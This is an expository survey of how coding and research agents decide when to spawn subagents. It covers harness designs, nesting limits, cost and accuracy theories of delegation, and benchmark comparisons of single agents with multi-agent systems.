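# Evaluating agents' judgment about when to spawn and delegate to subagents

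## What does an agent decide when it delegates?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands or searching the web, and using the results to choose its next step. On a long task, many agents can also spawn subagents, which means starting other agents partway through and giving them some of the work. The agent that holds the user's task is called the orchestrator, or main agent. Each subagent receives a written brief, works separately and reports back to the orchestrator, which combines the reports. Delegating can save time and money or waste both, depending on how good the orchestrator's decisions are.

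A language model by itself only produces text. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is the software around the model. The harness offers the model a set of tools, runs the actions the model picks, and enforces limits. Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Hermes (Nous Research) are harnesses that appear often below.

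The model keeps no memory from one step to the next, so at every step the harness sends it the whole session again: the instructions, the user's request, and each earlier action and its result. This text is the model's context, and the user pays for it at every step. Providers give a steep discount on text they have already stored, but *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu et al., 2026) found that rereading the context still made up as much as 73% of the cost of the longest sessions analysed.

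Two small tasks serve as running examples. In the first, a web service crashes when a request lacks a certain header, and the fix changes three files: the parser, the code that uses its output, and a test. In the second, a user wants a table of the renewal terms in thirty contracts.

### One delegation, step by step

Suppose the orchestrator decides to split the contracts into three batches of ten. It calls the harness's spawn tool three times and writes a brief for each call. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a brief should give the exact question, the sources and tools the subagent may use, the answer format, the success criteria, and when to stop and report uncertainty. The first brief might tell the subagent to read contracts 1 to 10 in a given folder, list the renewal date and notice period of each with the page number, write "none found" where either is missing,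 and change nothing.

The harness then starts a new run of a model, usually with an almost empty context. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that most subagents in Claude Code begin with their own standing instructions, the brief, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the repository's status. They don't receive the user's conversation with the orchestrator or the contents of files the orchestrator has already read. A subagent has to rediscover anything the brief leaves out, or work without it.

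Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation* illustrates the point with a bug like the one above. "Fix the error" is a bad brief because the subagent cannot tell which error is meant. A good brief includes the file, line and error message, and the fact that the parser returns nothing when the header is missing. But an orchestrator that can write the good brief has already found the cause and has only a few lines left to change.

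Some harnesses can copy context instead. A "fork" in Claude Code inherits the entire conversation. Codex can pass on the full history or only the last few turns, and Barbaste and colleagues found that it filters out intermediate tool calls and reasoning from the copy. Copying means the orchestrator doesn't have to explain the context, but the subagent starts with material it may not need.

The subagent works through its own series of steps with its own tools, then returns a short report. In *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the report typically contains a summary of the result, any files produced, and error messages if something failed. Only this report enters the orchestrator's context, while the ten contracts stay in the subagent's.

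### The separate decisions

Ruan and colleagues describe a subagent by its instruction, context, tools and model, which the orchestrator must specify each time. The orchestrator also has to decide whether to delegate at all, how to divide the work, how many subagents to run at once, and whether to check their results.

| Decision | The crash in three files | The thirty contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to delegate | Probably not: the three changes depend on one another | Probably: no contract depends on another |
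| How to split the work | One subagent per file would part the parser from the code that relies on it | By contract, in batches |
| How many to run at once | None, or one reviewer at the end | Three, ten or thirty |
| Which model | A strong one, if any | Perhaps a cheaper one, if the terms are easy to find |
| What context | The error, its cause, how to run the tests | The question, the file names, the table's columns |
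| What tools and permissions | Editing and running tests | Reading only |
| Whether to check | Run the tests | Re-read a few contracts |

An orchestrator can get some of these decisions right and others wrong in the same run. It may split the contracts sensibly but leave "renewal" undefined, so that three subagents return incompatible tables. A single score for the run would not show which decision was wrong.

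Harness makers and benchmark designers have written rules of thumb for the first decision. Anthropic recommends staying in the main conversation for quick, targeted changes, for work that needs frequent back-and-forth, and for phases that share a lot of context. It recommends subagents for self-contained work that produces a lot of output and can be returned as a summary. The prompt in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation in tool-heavy office work, is stricter. It permits delegation only if the subtask needs more than one reasoning step or more than one tool call in sequence, and if the result can be verified independently. By that test, looking up one date in one contract is too small to delegate, but a batch of ten such lookups qualifies.

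### Why delegate, and what it costs

The most common reason to delegate is to keep the main agent's context cleaner. If each contract runs to 5,000 tokens (a token is a piece of text, often a short word), a single agent that reads all thirty carries 150,000 tokens of contract into every later step. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* compares subagents to browser tabs, where someone can follow a tangent without losing their place in the main task. Park and colleagues roughly estimated the benefit by replaying benchmark sessions as if each independent subtask had carried only the history it needed. Costs fell by 2% in the shortest sessions and 30% in the longest, though the replays left out the work of writing briefs and reading reports.

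Another reason to delegate is speed, since three subagents can read three batches at the same time. A subagent can also be a specialist, with its own instructions, a narrower set of tools or a cheaper model. It can also check work it didn't do. The review command in Hermes starts a new subagent, gives it the last ten messages of the conversation as evidence, and leaves it to open the files and run the code itself.

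Delegation also has drawbacks. OpenAI's *Subagents* warns that such workflows use more tokens than comparable single-agent runs, because every subagent does its own model and tool work. Information also gets lost or distorted when it passes between agents (handoff loss), because the orchestrator's brief or the subagent's report leaves out something its writer had learned. The orchestrator may have to wait for the slowest subagent. The results can also be hard to combine. Three tables of contract terms are easy to join, but three agents editing one program may undo each other's changes. A companion page on the concepts, also titled *Subagents*, therefore recommends parallel agents for read-heavy work and more care where several agents write. Long reports can also fill the orchestrator's context, which delegation was mainly meant to keep clean.

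### Who holds the decision

An orchestrator can show judgment only where it has a choice. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) studied the source code of 13 open-source coding agents in the spring of 2026 and sorted them by what determines the next step. In Aider, the user determines it and selects the files, and the model has no tools to call. In Agentless and AutoCodeRover, a program runs a fixed sequence of phases and calls the model at set points. Nine of the 13 let the model choose its next action, and one more, Prometheus, mixes the model's choices with a fixed sequence.

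Only five of the 13 let the orchestrator spawn subagents explicitly, and they differ in how much control they give the model. Codex gave the model tools to start, message, wait for and close subagents. In OpenCode, the model picks from a list of specialists, but the harness fixes what each specialist may do. Barbaste and colleagues found some form of multi-agent work in nine of eleven systems in July 2026, one of them only through an extension. The two samples only partly overlap, so the difference is weak evidence of a trend.

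Within a single product, the decision can also be made by either the model or the user. Claude Code normally leaves it to the model, which compares the task with a short description of each available subagent. Users can suggest a subagent by naming it in ordinary words, but the model may decline. Selecting the subagent with an @-mention guarantees that it runs, although the model still writes the brief. Users can also prevent all delegation by blocking the spawn tool.

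Codex has been more restrictive. OpenAI states that Codex spawns subagents only when the user explicitly asks. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, Codex already worked this way before version 0.142 (June 2026), which named this behaviour "explicit-request-only" and added a "proactive" mode that lets Codex delegate unasked. Barbaste and colleagues found both modes in the July source code, along with one that disables delegation, and report that the highest reasoning setting, "ultra", comes with automatic delegation.

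These settings affect what a run can measure. If a model spawns nothing under a rule that forbids spawning without permission, it has followed the rule, and the run gives no evidence about its judgment. A prompt that orders the model to use subagents also leaves the first decision, whether to delegate, untested. Ruan and colleagues' orchestrator is an extreme case because it can only delegate or finish, and never acts on the task itself. An experiment with it can test the quality of the briefs but hardly the choice between delegating and working alone.

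The harness may also remove smaller decisions, such as which model a subagent uses. In a July 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning*, a user of Codex 0.144.5 reported that the spawn tool shown to two GPT-5.6 models accepted a task name, a message and an amount of history to copy, but not a choice of model for the subagent. Hermes, in its default configuration, likewise runs every subagent on one model that the user sets in advance. An evaluation therefore shouldn't penalize an orchestrator in either harness for using an expensive model for its subagents.

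### Limits on depth and number

Most harnesses also limit how many subagents can run at once and how deeply they can nest (subagents spawning their own subagents). By default, Codex allows six open agent threads and one level of subagents. OpenAI keeps nesting shallow because deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of spawning, which increases token use, delay and load on the user's machine. Hermes also allows one level by default and runs up to ten subagents at once. The coding agent Mistral Vibe runs them one at a time.

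Claude Code's limits on subagents changed several times between June and August 2026, so counts of subagents per task from those two months come from different rules, even if the model is the same. In June, Anthropic (2026) first let subagents spawn subagents, up to five levels deep, with the cap meant to prevent runaway trees. On July 21, version 2.1.217 turned nesting off by default and capped the number of simultaneous subagents at 20, as Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) reported. Before then, a single message could start an unlimited number of background agents. When the orchestrator reaches a limit, it now does the work itself or asks the user to raise the setting, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026). By August, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* gave the nesting limit as three levels.

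### A good decision and a good result

It would be convenient to judge delegation by whether the task succeeded. The trouble is that success depends on luck as well as on the decision. Ruan and colleagues write the orchestrator's goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{Success}\} - \lambda \cdot \text{Cost}\big]$$

Here π is the orchestrator's way of choosing, and the bracket scores one run as 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus the run's cost multiplied by a weight λ. 𝔼 is the average over many runs. A good decision has a high average score, given what the orchestrator could see when it chose, though the score of any single run may differ from that average.

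As a hypothetical example of how much the two can differ, let λ be 0.05, so that saving a dollar is worth five percentage points of success.

| Task | Way of working | Chance of success | Cost | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty contracts | Alone | 60% | $2 | 0.50 |
| Thirty contracts | Three subagents | 90% | $4 | 0.70 |
| Three-file crash | Alone | 95% | $1 | 0.90 |
| Three-file crash | Three subagents | 95% | $4 | 0.75 |

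Delegating the contracts is the right choice, but a benchmark that records only success would count it as a failure in one run out of ten. The same benchmark would count delegating the crash as a success in 19 runs out of 20, even though it is wasteful. Delegating the crash is over-delegation, which means starting subagents on a task that the orchestrator would have done as well or better alone. Working alone on the contracts would be under-delegation.

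To tell them apart, a tester needs to know what would have happened without delegation. This requires a single-agent baseline, in which one agent does the same task but may not delegate, and enough repeated runs to estimate an average. A tester can also score how the agent worked, such as whom it delegated to and what brief it gave. Such a process metric can catch a careless brief in a run that happened to end well, but it depends on the tester's own idea of good delegation.

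Whether delegating is the right decision also depends partly on how much the user values money relative to success. With the numbers above, delegating the contracts is better only if a dollar is worth less to the user than 15 percentage points of success. Delegating the crash is wrong for any user who cares about cost, because the subagents add cost without raising the chance of success.

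## When should delegation pay, in theory?

The worked example above assumed a known chance of success for each way of working, but a real orchestrator doesn't know these chances when it chooses. Researchers have proposed several theories of what determines them, based on how the steps of a task depend on one another, how fast a model's accuracy drops as its context grows, how much information is lost in a handoff, and how far the available agents differ in skill. Each theory leaves out a factor that is central to another, so their conclusions can look contradictory.

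### How much rereading a split saves

In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat a finished run as a graph. Every step is a point, and an arrow runs from an earlier step to a later one if deleting the earlier result from the context would make the later action clearly worse. Some arrows are bridge edges, meaning that removing any one of them splits the graph into two pieces. Only one item of information has to pass between the two pieces, so a different agent could do each.

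Reading contract 7 may take several steps, but only its row of terms goes into the final table. The arrow from that row to the table is a bridge, as are the arrows for the other 29 rows, meaning that removing any one of them would disconnect that contract's steps from the table. In the crash example, the new version of the parser determines what the calling code must do, and the test depends on both. Removing any one arrow leaves these three steps connected through the other two, so there is no good place to divide the work.

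Bridges matter because the user pays for an early result again at every later step. Yuan and colleagues write the context cost of a piece with n steps in a form equivalent to

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,(n-i) \;+\; \sum_{j} c_j\, r_j$$

Here c_i is the size of the item that step i adds, and n − i is the number of later steps that reread it. The second sum covers items from other pieces, where c_j is the size of item j and r_j is the number of steps that carry it, starting with the step that first needs it.

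If a run has forty steps that each add one unit of text, and they all share one context, later steps reread the first item 39 times, the second 38 times, and so on, for a total of 780 units. If there is a bridge in the middle, so that the second half needs only one item from the first, the halves can run in separate contexts. Each half then rereads 190 units, and carrying the one item for at most twenty steps adds at most 20 more, for a total of at most 400. But if the second half needs all twenty earlier items from its first step, carrying them adds 400 units instead of 20, and the total is 780 again.

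Yuan and colleagues prove that cutting a run at a bridge never raises this cost (their Lemma 1). Every step after the cut still rereads one earlier item, as it did before, but no longer rereads the rest of what came before the cut.

In this formula, however, starting an agent is free, so the lemma favours cutting at every bridge. In practice, each one has a start-up cost. Suppose this is 50 units for each extra agent, and that the forty steps can be cut evenly with one item carried across each cut:

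| Agents | Rereading own items | Carried items | Start-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 0 | 0 | 780 |
| 2 | 380 | 20 | 50 | 450 |
| 4 | 180 | 30 | 150 | 360 |
| 8 | 80 | 35 | 350 | 465 |
| 40 | 0 | 39 | 1,950 | 1,989 |

Splitting the work evenly among four agents gives the lowest total here. On a run of only ten steps, splitting in half would reduce the total from 45 units to 25, but starting a second agent would add more than the 20 units saved. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) has a similar example from coding. A single agent uses 300 tokens on three steps. Dividing the steps among a planner, a debugger and a patcher requires two handoffs. Each handoff uses 25 tokens for the message and 20 for the receiver to work out what the message left out. The total rises to 390 because the split saves no tokens elsewhere.

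The formula also leaves out compression of old context and prices every unit equally. Because providers charge less for text they have already stored, the saving in dollars would usually be smaller than the saving in units.

### Testing the bridge-edge rule

The graph is known only after the run, because it records which results the agent turned out to need, so an orchestrator has to predict the bridges before it reaches them. Yuan and colleagues built SAIGE (Semantic-Aware Incremental Graph Evolution) to do this. After each step, SAIGE estimates which later steps will use the result. If only one will, and removing the arrow between the two steps would split the graph as known so far, SAIGE gives the work that follows to a subagent and waits for it to finish. The subagent looks up earlier results when it needs them instead of receiving them all at the start.

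The experiments, published in October 2026, compared SAIGE with a single agent and with three general multi-agent methods, TDAG, DynTaskMAS and Graph-of-Agents. All of them ran in the Codex harness, with at most four agents and no nesting. Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of hard command-line tasks, and in NL2Repo the agent writes a whole Python library from one specification. Deep Research Bench II scores research reports, and AgentIF-OneDay covers everyday assistant tasks. Scores are out of 100:

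| Benchmark | Model | Single agent | Three general methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.1 | 69.1–73.1 | 75.1 |
| NL2Repo | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 |
| NL2Repo | GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 | 45.4–52.3 | 53.3 |
| Deep Research Bench II | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 |
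| Deep Research Bench II | GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.8 | 50.9–54.2 | 55.7 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.3 | 62.8–67.2 | 74.4 |

The general methods scored below the single agent in all twelve comparisons on Terminal-Bench and NL2Repo. On the research and everyday tasks, they scored above it in nine of twelve, and all three exceptions came from Graph-of-Agents. SAIGE avoided most of the loss on Terminal-Bench and NL2Repo but didn't clearly beat the single agent. On the everyday tasks, it gained 18 and 12 points.

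The evidence that delegation reduces the amount of text agents process is much weaker, which is a problem for a theory that relies on that reduction. SAIGE read only 2% to 5% less text than the single agent on the research and everyday tasks, and it wrote almost three times as much on the research tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it read 7% to 13% more on the other two benchmarks. So the higher scores probably don't come from rereading less text. An analysis of failed DeepSeek runs suggests another explanation. Single agents on research and everyday tasks often stopped before finishing, apparently because they lost track of the work as the context grew.

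Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference between benchmarks to coding runs having fewer bridges. They also labelled the bridges in completed AgentIF-OneDay runs and found an average of 2.82 per task, enough to divide a run into just under four pieces. SAIGE's score on that benchmark with DeepSeek-V4-Pro did peak at four agents, with 71.8 compared with 62.5 for two and 64.0 for six. Going from four agents to six also nearly doubled the amount of text read. Letting subagents spawn their own subagents lowered the four-agent score to 66.4.

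SAIGE had difficulty predicting bridges, with an F1 score of 0.66 on the same benchmark and model. F1 combines the share of predicted bridges that were real with the share of real bridges that SAIGE found. The score per token correlated more strongly with avoiding false bridges than with finding all the real ones.

A missed bridge can stall a run. In a Terminal-Bench task to compile the game Doom for an emulated MIPS processor, the predicted graph left out the bridge from the emulator's memory layout to the build settings. The agent that configured the build lacked information it needed and kept changing unrelated compiler flags, while another agent kept rebuilding and testing the result, so neither made progress. A false bridge can also stall a run, because a subagent may wait for information that never arrives.

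### Why a handoff cannot add information

The context-cost formula leaves open whether the agents get the right answer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, an April 2026 paper, argue that splitting the work cannot improve accuracy if the single agent has the same information and makes full use of it. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the agent has seen, and M the message it passes on. The sender writes M from C alone, so

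$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data processing inequality, a standard theorem. A more intuitive version is that an agent holding C could write M to itself, ignore everything else, and decide exactly as the receiver would. The best possible single agent therefore does at least as well as the best possible pair.

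The theorem compares an orchestrator and its subagent with a single agent that has read all thirty contracts itself. It is therefore consistent with the contracts example, where a subagent that opens contract 12 brings the orchestrator new facts.

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) makes a related distinction that is useful for deciding when to start a reviewer. It splits a planner's risk of error into the risk that would remain even if the planner made the best use of its information, and the additional risk from using that information badly. Reviewing the same reports can reduce only the additional risk, so reducing the rest requires opening another source. A subagent that checks the contract table against the other subagents' summaries may catch an inconsistency, but it can't restore a clause that the summaries left out.

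How much a handoff loses also depends on what the orchestrator asks for. In Ao and colleagues' example, a service centre has capacity for eleven of twelve appointments and needs one outside provider. A specialist could report either whether a particular provider is available or whether any provider is. The two reports are equally short and accurate. If the answer to the narrow question is yes, the plan is complete. If the answer to the broad question is yes, the planner knows which record to open next but still has to read it. Which report is better depends on how likely each answer is and how much work another reading takes, so a report's length and accuracy aren't enough to determine its value.

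Tran and Kiela tested their argument on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The models were Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs, including a chain of workers, parallel workers on separate subtasks, and a debate. Every system had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning, not counting the prompt or the final answer.

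With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% correct and the multi-agent designs between 33.3% and 38.8%. With 10,000, the single agent averaged 42.6% and the multi-agent designs between 38.7% and 42.3%, so the best of them nearly matched it. The single agent lost clearly only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning in any design. Results for individual models varied more. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate scored 3 to 5 points above the ordinary single agent at every budget. Debate may have used more of the same nominal budget, because it makes several calls and Tran and Kiela found that a single Gemini call tends to produce much less visible thinking than its budget allows.

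These results support using a single agent by default for short questions answered from text. They are weaker evidence about long tasks with tools, which Tran and Kiela excluded. A limit on thinking tokens also excludes the repeated reading that makes up most of the cost of a long session. The next section covers several teams' comparisons of single agents and subagents on coding and other long tasks.

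The theorem also assumes that the agent uses everything in its context. If it overlooks half of a long context, a good summary may be more useful than the original, even though the summary contains less information. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the context given to Qwen3-30B, with a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens. The single agent still did better when they masked 30% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, but the chain of workers did better at 70%. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences did not produce the same reversal, so splitting helped when the relevant text was hard to tell from misleading text, not whenever there was more to read.

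### When a long context costs more than a handoff

Randomly damaged text is a crude substitute for the context an agent builds up while working. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, October 2026) instead makes accuracy depend on how much text has accumulated. In its theory, a task is a chain of L steps and succeeds only if every step does. Each step adds text to the context, and the more text there is, the more likely a step is to fail. An agent can start afresh from a short summary, but the summary may have lost some information.

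They measure both effects in log-loss, the negative logarithm of the chance of success. Log-losses add up over the steps of a run, and a small one is close to a chance of failure, so 0.02 means about 2%. The attention tax at a step is the extra log-loss from carrying the full history rather than a summary. The handoff tax, h, is the log-loss from whatever the summary left out. If a new agent takes over after every step, splitting is better when

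$$\sum_{t=2}^{L} a_t > (L-1)\,h$$

where a_t is the attention tax at step t. In words, the average attention tax over the run has to exceed the cost of a handoff.

Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that works through a ledger one transaction at a time. Each transaction adds 400 tokens, and a summary takes 300. They assume that a fresh agent fails about 1% of the time at each step, that an agent keeping all earlier transactions in context fails 5% of the time at the 22nd transaction, and that each handoff carries a penalty of 0.02. With these numbers, the attention tax overtakes the handoff tax at the twelfth transaction. Earlier handoffs do more harm than good, and the later savings make up for them only if the ledger has at least 22 transactions.

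Handing off after every transaction is rarely best, though. When each added token raises the log-loss by the same amount λ and each step adds k tokens, the best number of steps per agent on a long task is about

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{\lambda k}}$$

For the ledger, this gives 4.5. If each agent handles four transactions, a single handoff is already worthwhile on a ledger of eight. The second agent carries 1,300 fewer tokens at each of its four steps, which reduces log-loss by 0.026, more than the 0.02 the handoff adds.

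If accuracy doesn't fall at all as context grows, every handoff in this theory is a loss. Anchan and Sen, who reach the same conclusion as Tran and Kiela in this case, argue that much of the dispute over multi-agent systems comes from theorists assuming different curves for accuracy against context length. They also note that a single agent could get the benefit of delegation by clearing its context between independent parts of the task and keeping a note. The gain comes from the fresh context, whether or not the harness calls the fresh run a subagent.

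Their other condition is for choosing between a vote among several agents that answer the same question and one agent that thinks longer, with the same total budget. Adding voters removes the errors they make independently but not the cases in which most of them fail together. A single agent also keeps making some errors however long it thinks. With enough agents, voting is more accurate if the shared errors are rarer than the errors that remain after long thought. For example, if each agent fails 5.5% of the time and the correlation between their failures is 0.12, the error rate of a large vote levels off at 3.1% or less. Voting would then be better if one agent's error rate stays above 3.1% however long it thinks. Anchan and Sen have not tested this condition on a real task.

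They did test the condition for splitting, using gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, at its low reasoning setting. The ledgers contained deposits, withdrawals and fees, along with entries that referred to much earlier ones only by number. One agent worked through the entire ledger in a single conversation. In the other system, a fresh agent took over every five transactions with a note of roughly 300 tokens. Anchan and Sen estimated the attention curve from single-agent runs, where failures per step rose from 2.7% below 2,000 tokens of context to 71% above 36,000. They estimated the handoff tax from a separate set of 100 ledgers by running the same five transactions twice, once with the full history and once from a note. From these measurements they calculated how often each system should succeed:

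| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Fresh agents, predicted | Fresh agents, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

Success here means getting every non-fee transaction right and carrying the balance forward correctly in every note. Fresh agents also reached the correct final balance more often, in 64% of the 20-transaction ledgers compared with 49% for the single agent.

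The predictions are close to the results but less independent of them than they look, because Anchan and Sen settled the details of the analysis after all the runs had finished. They estimated the handoff tax at 0.036, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so it could be zero. They put the crossover at ten transactions, with a range of 6 to 27, but ran no ledger shorter than 20, and nobody has yet observed the single agent winning below the crossover.

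The curve also depends on the task and on what counts as failure. In an earlier pilot with the same model, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before arithmetic problems. The arithmetic got hardly any worse, but the share of responses without the required answer line rose from 0% to 25.5%. A stronger model would probably have a flatter curve on the ledger task, which would move the crossover to longer tasks. An orchestrator therefore can't apply one model's rule, such as "split after ten steps," to another model.

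### When the agents differ in skill

The theories so far assume that subagents are about as capable as the orchestrator. Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, ask how much there is to gain from choosing between agents with different strengths. Their measure, the appropriateness of orchestration, is the accuracy from always choosing the best agent for the type of task, divided by the accuracy from choosing at random:

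$$\text{App} = \frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\text{rand}}}$$

Suppose agent A gets 90% of contract questions and 50% of coding questions right, and agent B does the reverse. Choosing the better agent for each question gives 90% accuracy and choosing at random gives 70%, a ratio of 1.29. If both agents scored 70% on both types, the ratio would be 1 and the choice wouldn't matter.

Random choice is a weak baseline. If A scored 90% on both types and B scored 50% on both, the ratio would again be 1.29, even though the best policy is to always use A. An orchestrator that can do the work itself should be compared with the best single agent. With that baseline, the ratio would still be 1.29 when the two agents complement each other, but it would fall to 1 when A is better at everything.

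Bhatt and colleagues divide a measure of expected accuracy by cost, which strongly favours cheap agents. Given a choice between a 90% accurate agent that costs a dollar and a 50% accurate agent that costs ten cents, their rule picks the weaker one, however serious a mistake would be. The formula from Ruan and colleagues in the previous section subtracts a weighted cost instead, so the weight can reflect how much the user values a correct answer.

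Bhatt and colleagues keep a running count of each agent's right and wrong answers on each type of task to learn who is good at what. People don't seem to do this well on their own. In a study with 80 participants, people answered maths questions and could spend points to hand a question to an AI system or another person, with no chance to override the answer. A pilot group without helpers had scored about 60%. Participants who chose for themselves when to hand over scored 58%, and those who received a suggestion for each question scored 61%. Accuracy reached 65.2% when a rule also forced participants to hand over the next question of the same type after a mistake. The differences between the first three figures are too small to mean much, but having helpers available did not by itself improve accuracy.

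### When to hand over partway through

An orchestrator can also begin a task itself and reconsider as it learns more. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, published in August 2026, treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, in which each further step costs something but brings new evidence. A small model starts on an answer and can pass the task to a larger one at any point. Let B_t be the probability, judged at step t, that the small model's finished answer would be right. If the only alternatives were to hand over now or finish alone, the small model should hand over when

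$$B_t < q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\,\kappa}{L}$$

Here q is the larger model's chance of success, γ the penalty for handing over, L the penalty for a wrong answer, κ the penalty for each step and T the number of steps. (L was the length of the task in Anchan and Sen's formula.) With the values in Shaikh's simulation (q = 0.9, γ = 0.15, L = 1, κ = 0.002 and T = 40), the small model should hand over at the last step if its own chance of success is below 75%. At the first step the threshold is 82.8%, because continuing would incur the penalty for the 39 remaining steps.

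This rule hands tasks over too early, since one more step may show whether the small model is on the right track. In the simulation, it handed over 68% of tasks and reached 93.4% accuracy. Shaikh's full solution, which accounts for the value of waiting, handed over 40% and reached 96.0% at lower cost.

Both rules depend on a good estimate of B_t. Shaikh proves that, at the threshold in the formula above, the average excess cost of a decision is at most the average error in that estimate multiplied by the cost of a wrong answer. An error changes the decision only when the estimate and the true probability fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The threshold is then at least as close to the true probability as the estimate is, so the size of the error limits the loss. In the contracts example, where saving a dollar was worth five percentage points of success, a wrong answer costs the equivalent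 of $20. An orchestrator that misjudges its own chances by an average of ten percentage points would lose at most $2 per decision on average.

Overconfidence is especially harmful because it prevents handovers that would have helped. Shaikh simulated it by making some failing runs look exactly like successful ones. Doing this to 30% of failing runs reduced accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7% and the handover rate from 47% to 37%.

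In a small test on real models, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B could pass 257 short programming tasks to the 7B version. The small model alone solved 62.3% of them, and the 7B model alone solved 80.9%. Handing over as soon as the estimated chance of success fell below 50% solved 74.7%, and the two models together wrote 2% fewer tokens than the small model did alone. Waiting until the small model had finished before choosing which tasks to pass on took 41% more tokens than the small model alone to reach 75%. These comparisons count tokens from both models equally, although the larger model's tokens cost more, so the early handovers still cost extra money. The test also used one fixed threshold rather than Shaikh's full solution.

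It also didn't include a real handoff. The larger model attempted every task from the beginning, and Shaikh combined the results afterwards. *The Handoff Tax* (August 2026), which uses the phrase for switching between different models, reports that a stronger model is much less effective when it inherits a weaker one's work. After taking over the full history, the stronger model recovered 47% of the difference in quality between the two models in the Claude pair and 36% in the GPT pair. Discarding the weaker model's history improved the result, but keeping the history helped when a stronger model handed over to a weaker one. So q also depends on which model did the earlier work and how much of that work the receiver sees, whereas Shaikh's formula treats q as a fixed property of the receiving model.

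*Handoff Curves* (2026) describes a way to measure this directly. One model takes the first k steps of a task and another takes the rest, and the experimenters record success and cost for different values of k. They run each combination from start to finish twice instead of estimating the results from old logs. A tester can use the resulting curves to check whether an agent handed over at a good moment.

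### What an agent would have to estimate

These theories mostly agree on when not to delegate. None of them gives a reason to split a task among equally capable agents if its steps depend closely on one another and the model can handle the context well. Adding agents helps in itself only when several of them vote on the same answer and fail for different reasons.

The theories differ in what they count. Yuan and colleagues' formula counts text read, Tran and Kiela hold thinking tokens equal, and Shaikh's test counts all the tokens written. The same split can appear to use little compute by one measure and a lot by another, as SAIGE did on the research tasks. None of the theories accounts for the value of finishing sooner, so they can't be used to decide how many subagents to run in parallel for speed.

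An orchestrator that wanted to apply them to the thirty contracts would need to estimate several quantities:

| Quantity | In the contracts example | Where an estimate could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence between parts | Does one contract amend another? | A quick look at titles and first pages |
| Loss of accuracy in a long context | Does the agent misread contract 28 after reading 27 others? | Earlier runs of the same model on similar work |
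| Loss in a handoff | Does a row omit an exception to the notice period? | Comparing a few reports with their contracts |
| Start-up cost | How long are the brief and the standing instructions? | Token counts, which the harness can supply |
| Each agent's chance of success | Can a cheaper model find the terms? | Its record on this type of task |
| Cost of a mistake | What happens if the user misses a renewal date? | The user |

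The orchestrator can rarely know these in advance, apart from the start-up cost, and it usually has only one attempt at the task. But it can gather some evidence before it decides. *Position* (May 2026), a paper on how systems should coordinate language models, recommends the standard rule from decision theory, which is to acquire more information only when its expected value exceeds its cost. The language models needn't reason this way themselves, as long as the system that directs them makes decisions consistent with the rule.

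Suppose the orchestrator estimates an 80% chance that the contracts are independent. If they are, delegating scores 0.70 on average and working alone scores 0.50, as in the previous section. If some contracts amend others, delegating scores only 0.40 and working alone still scores 0.50. Without checking, the orchestrator should delegate, for an expected score of 0.64. If it first checks whether the contracts are linked, it can work alone when they are, which raises the expected score to 0.66. At five percentage points to the dollar, that two-point gain makes the check worth up to 40 cents.

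## Do subagents beat a single agent on the same budget?

The best-known evidence for delegation comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system*, published on June 13, 2025. The system answers research questions by searching the web. An orchestrator running Claude Opus 4 divides each question among subagents running Claude Sonnet 4. On an internal test, the system scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 working alone. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system found them by splitting the search among subagents, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

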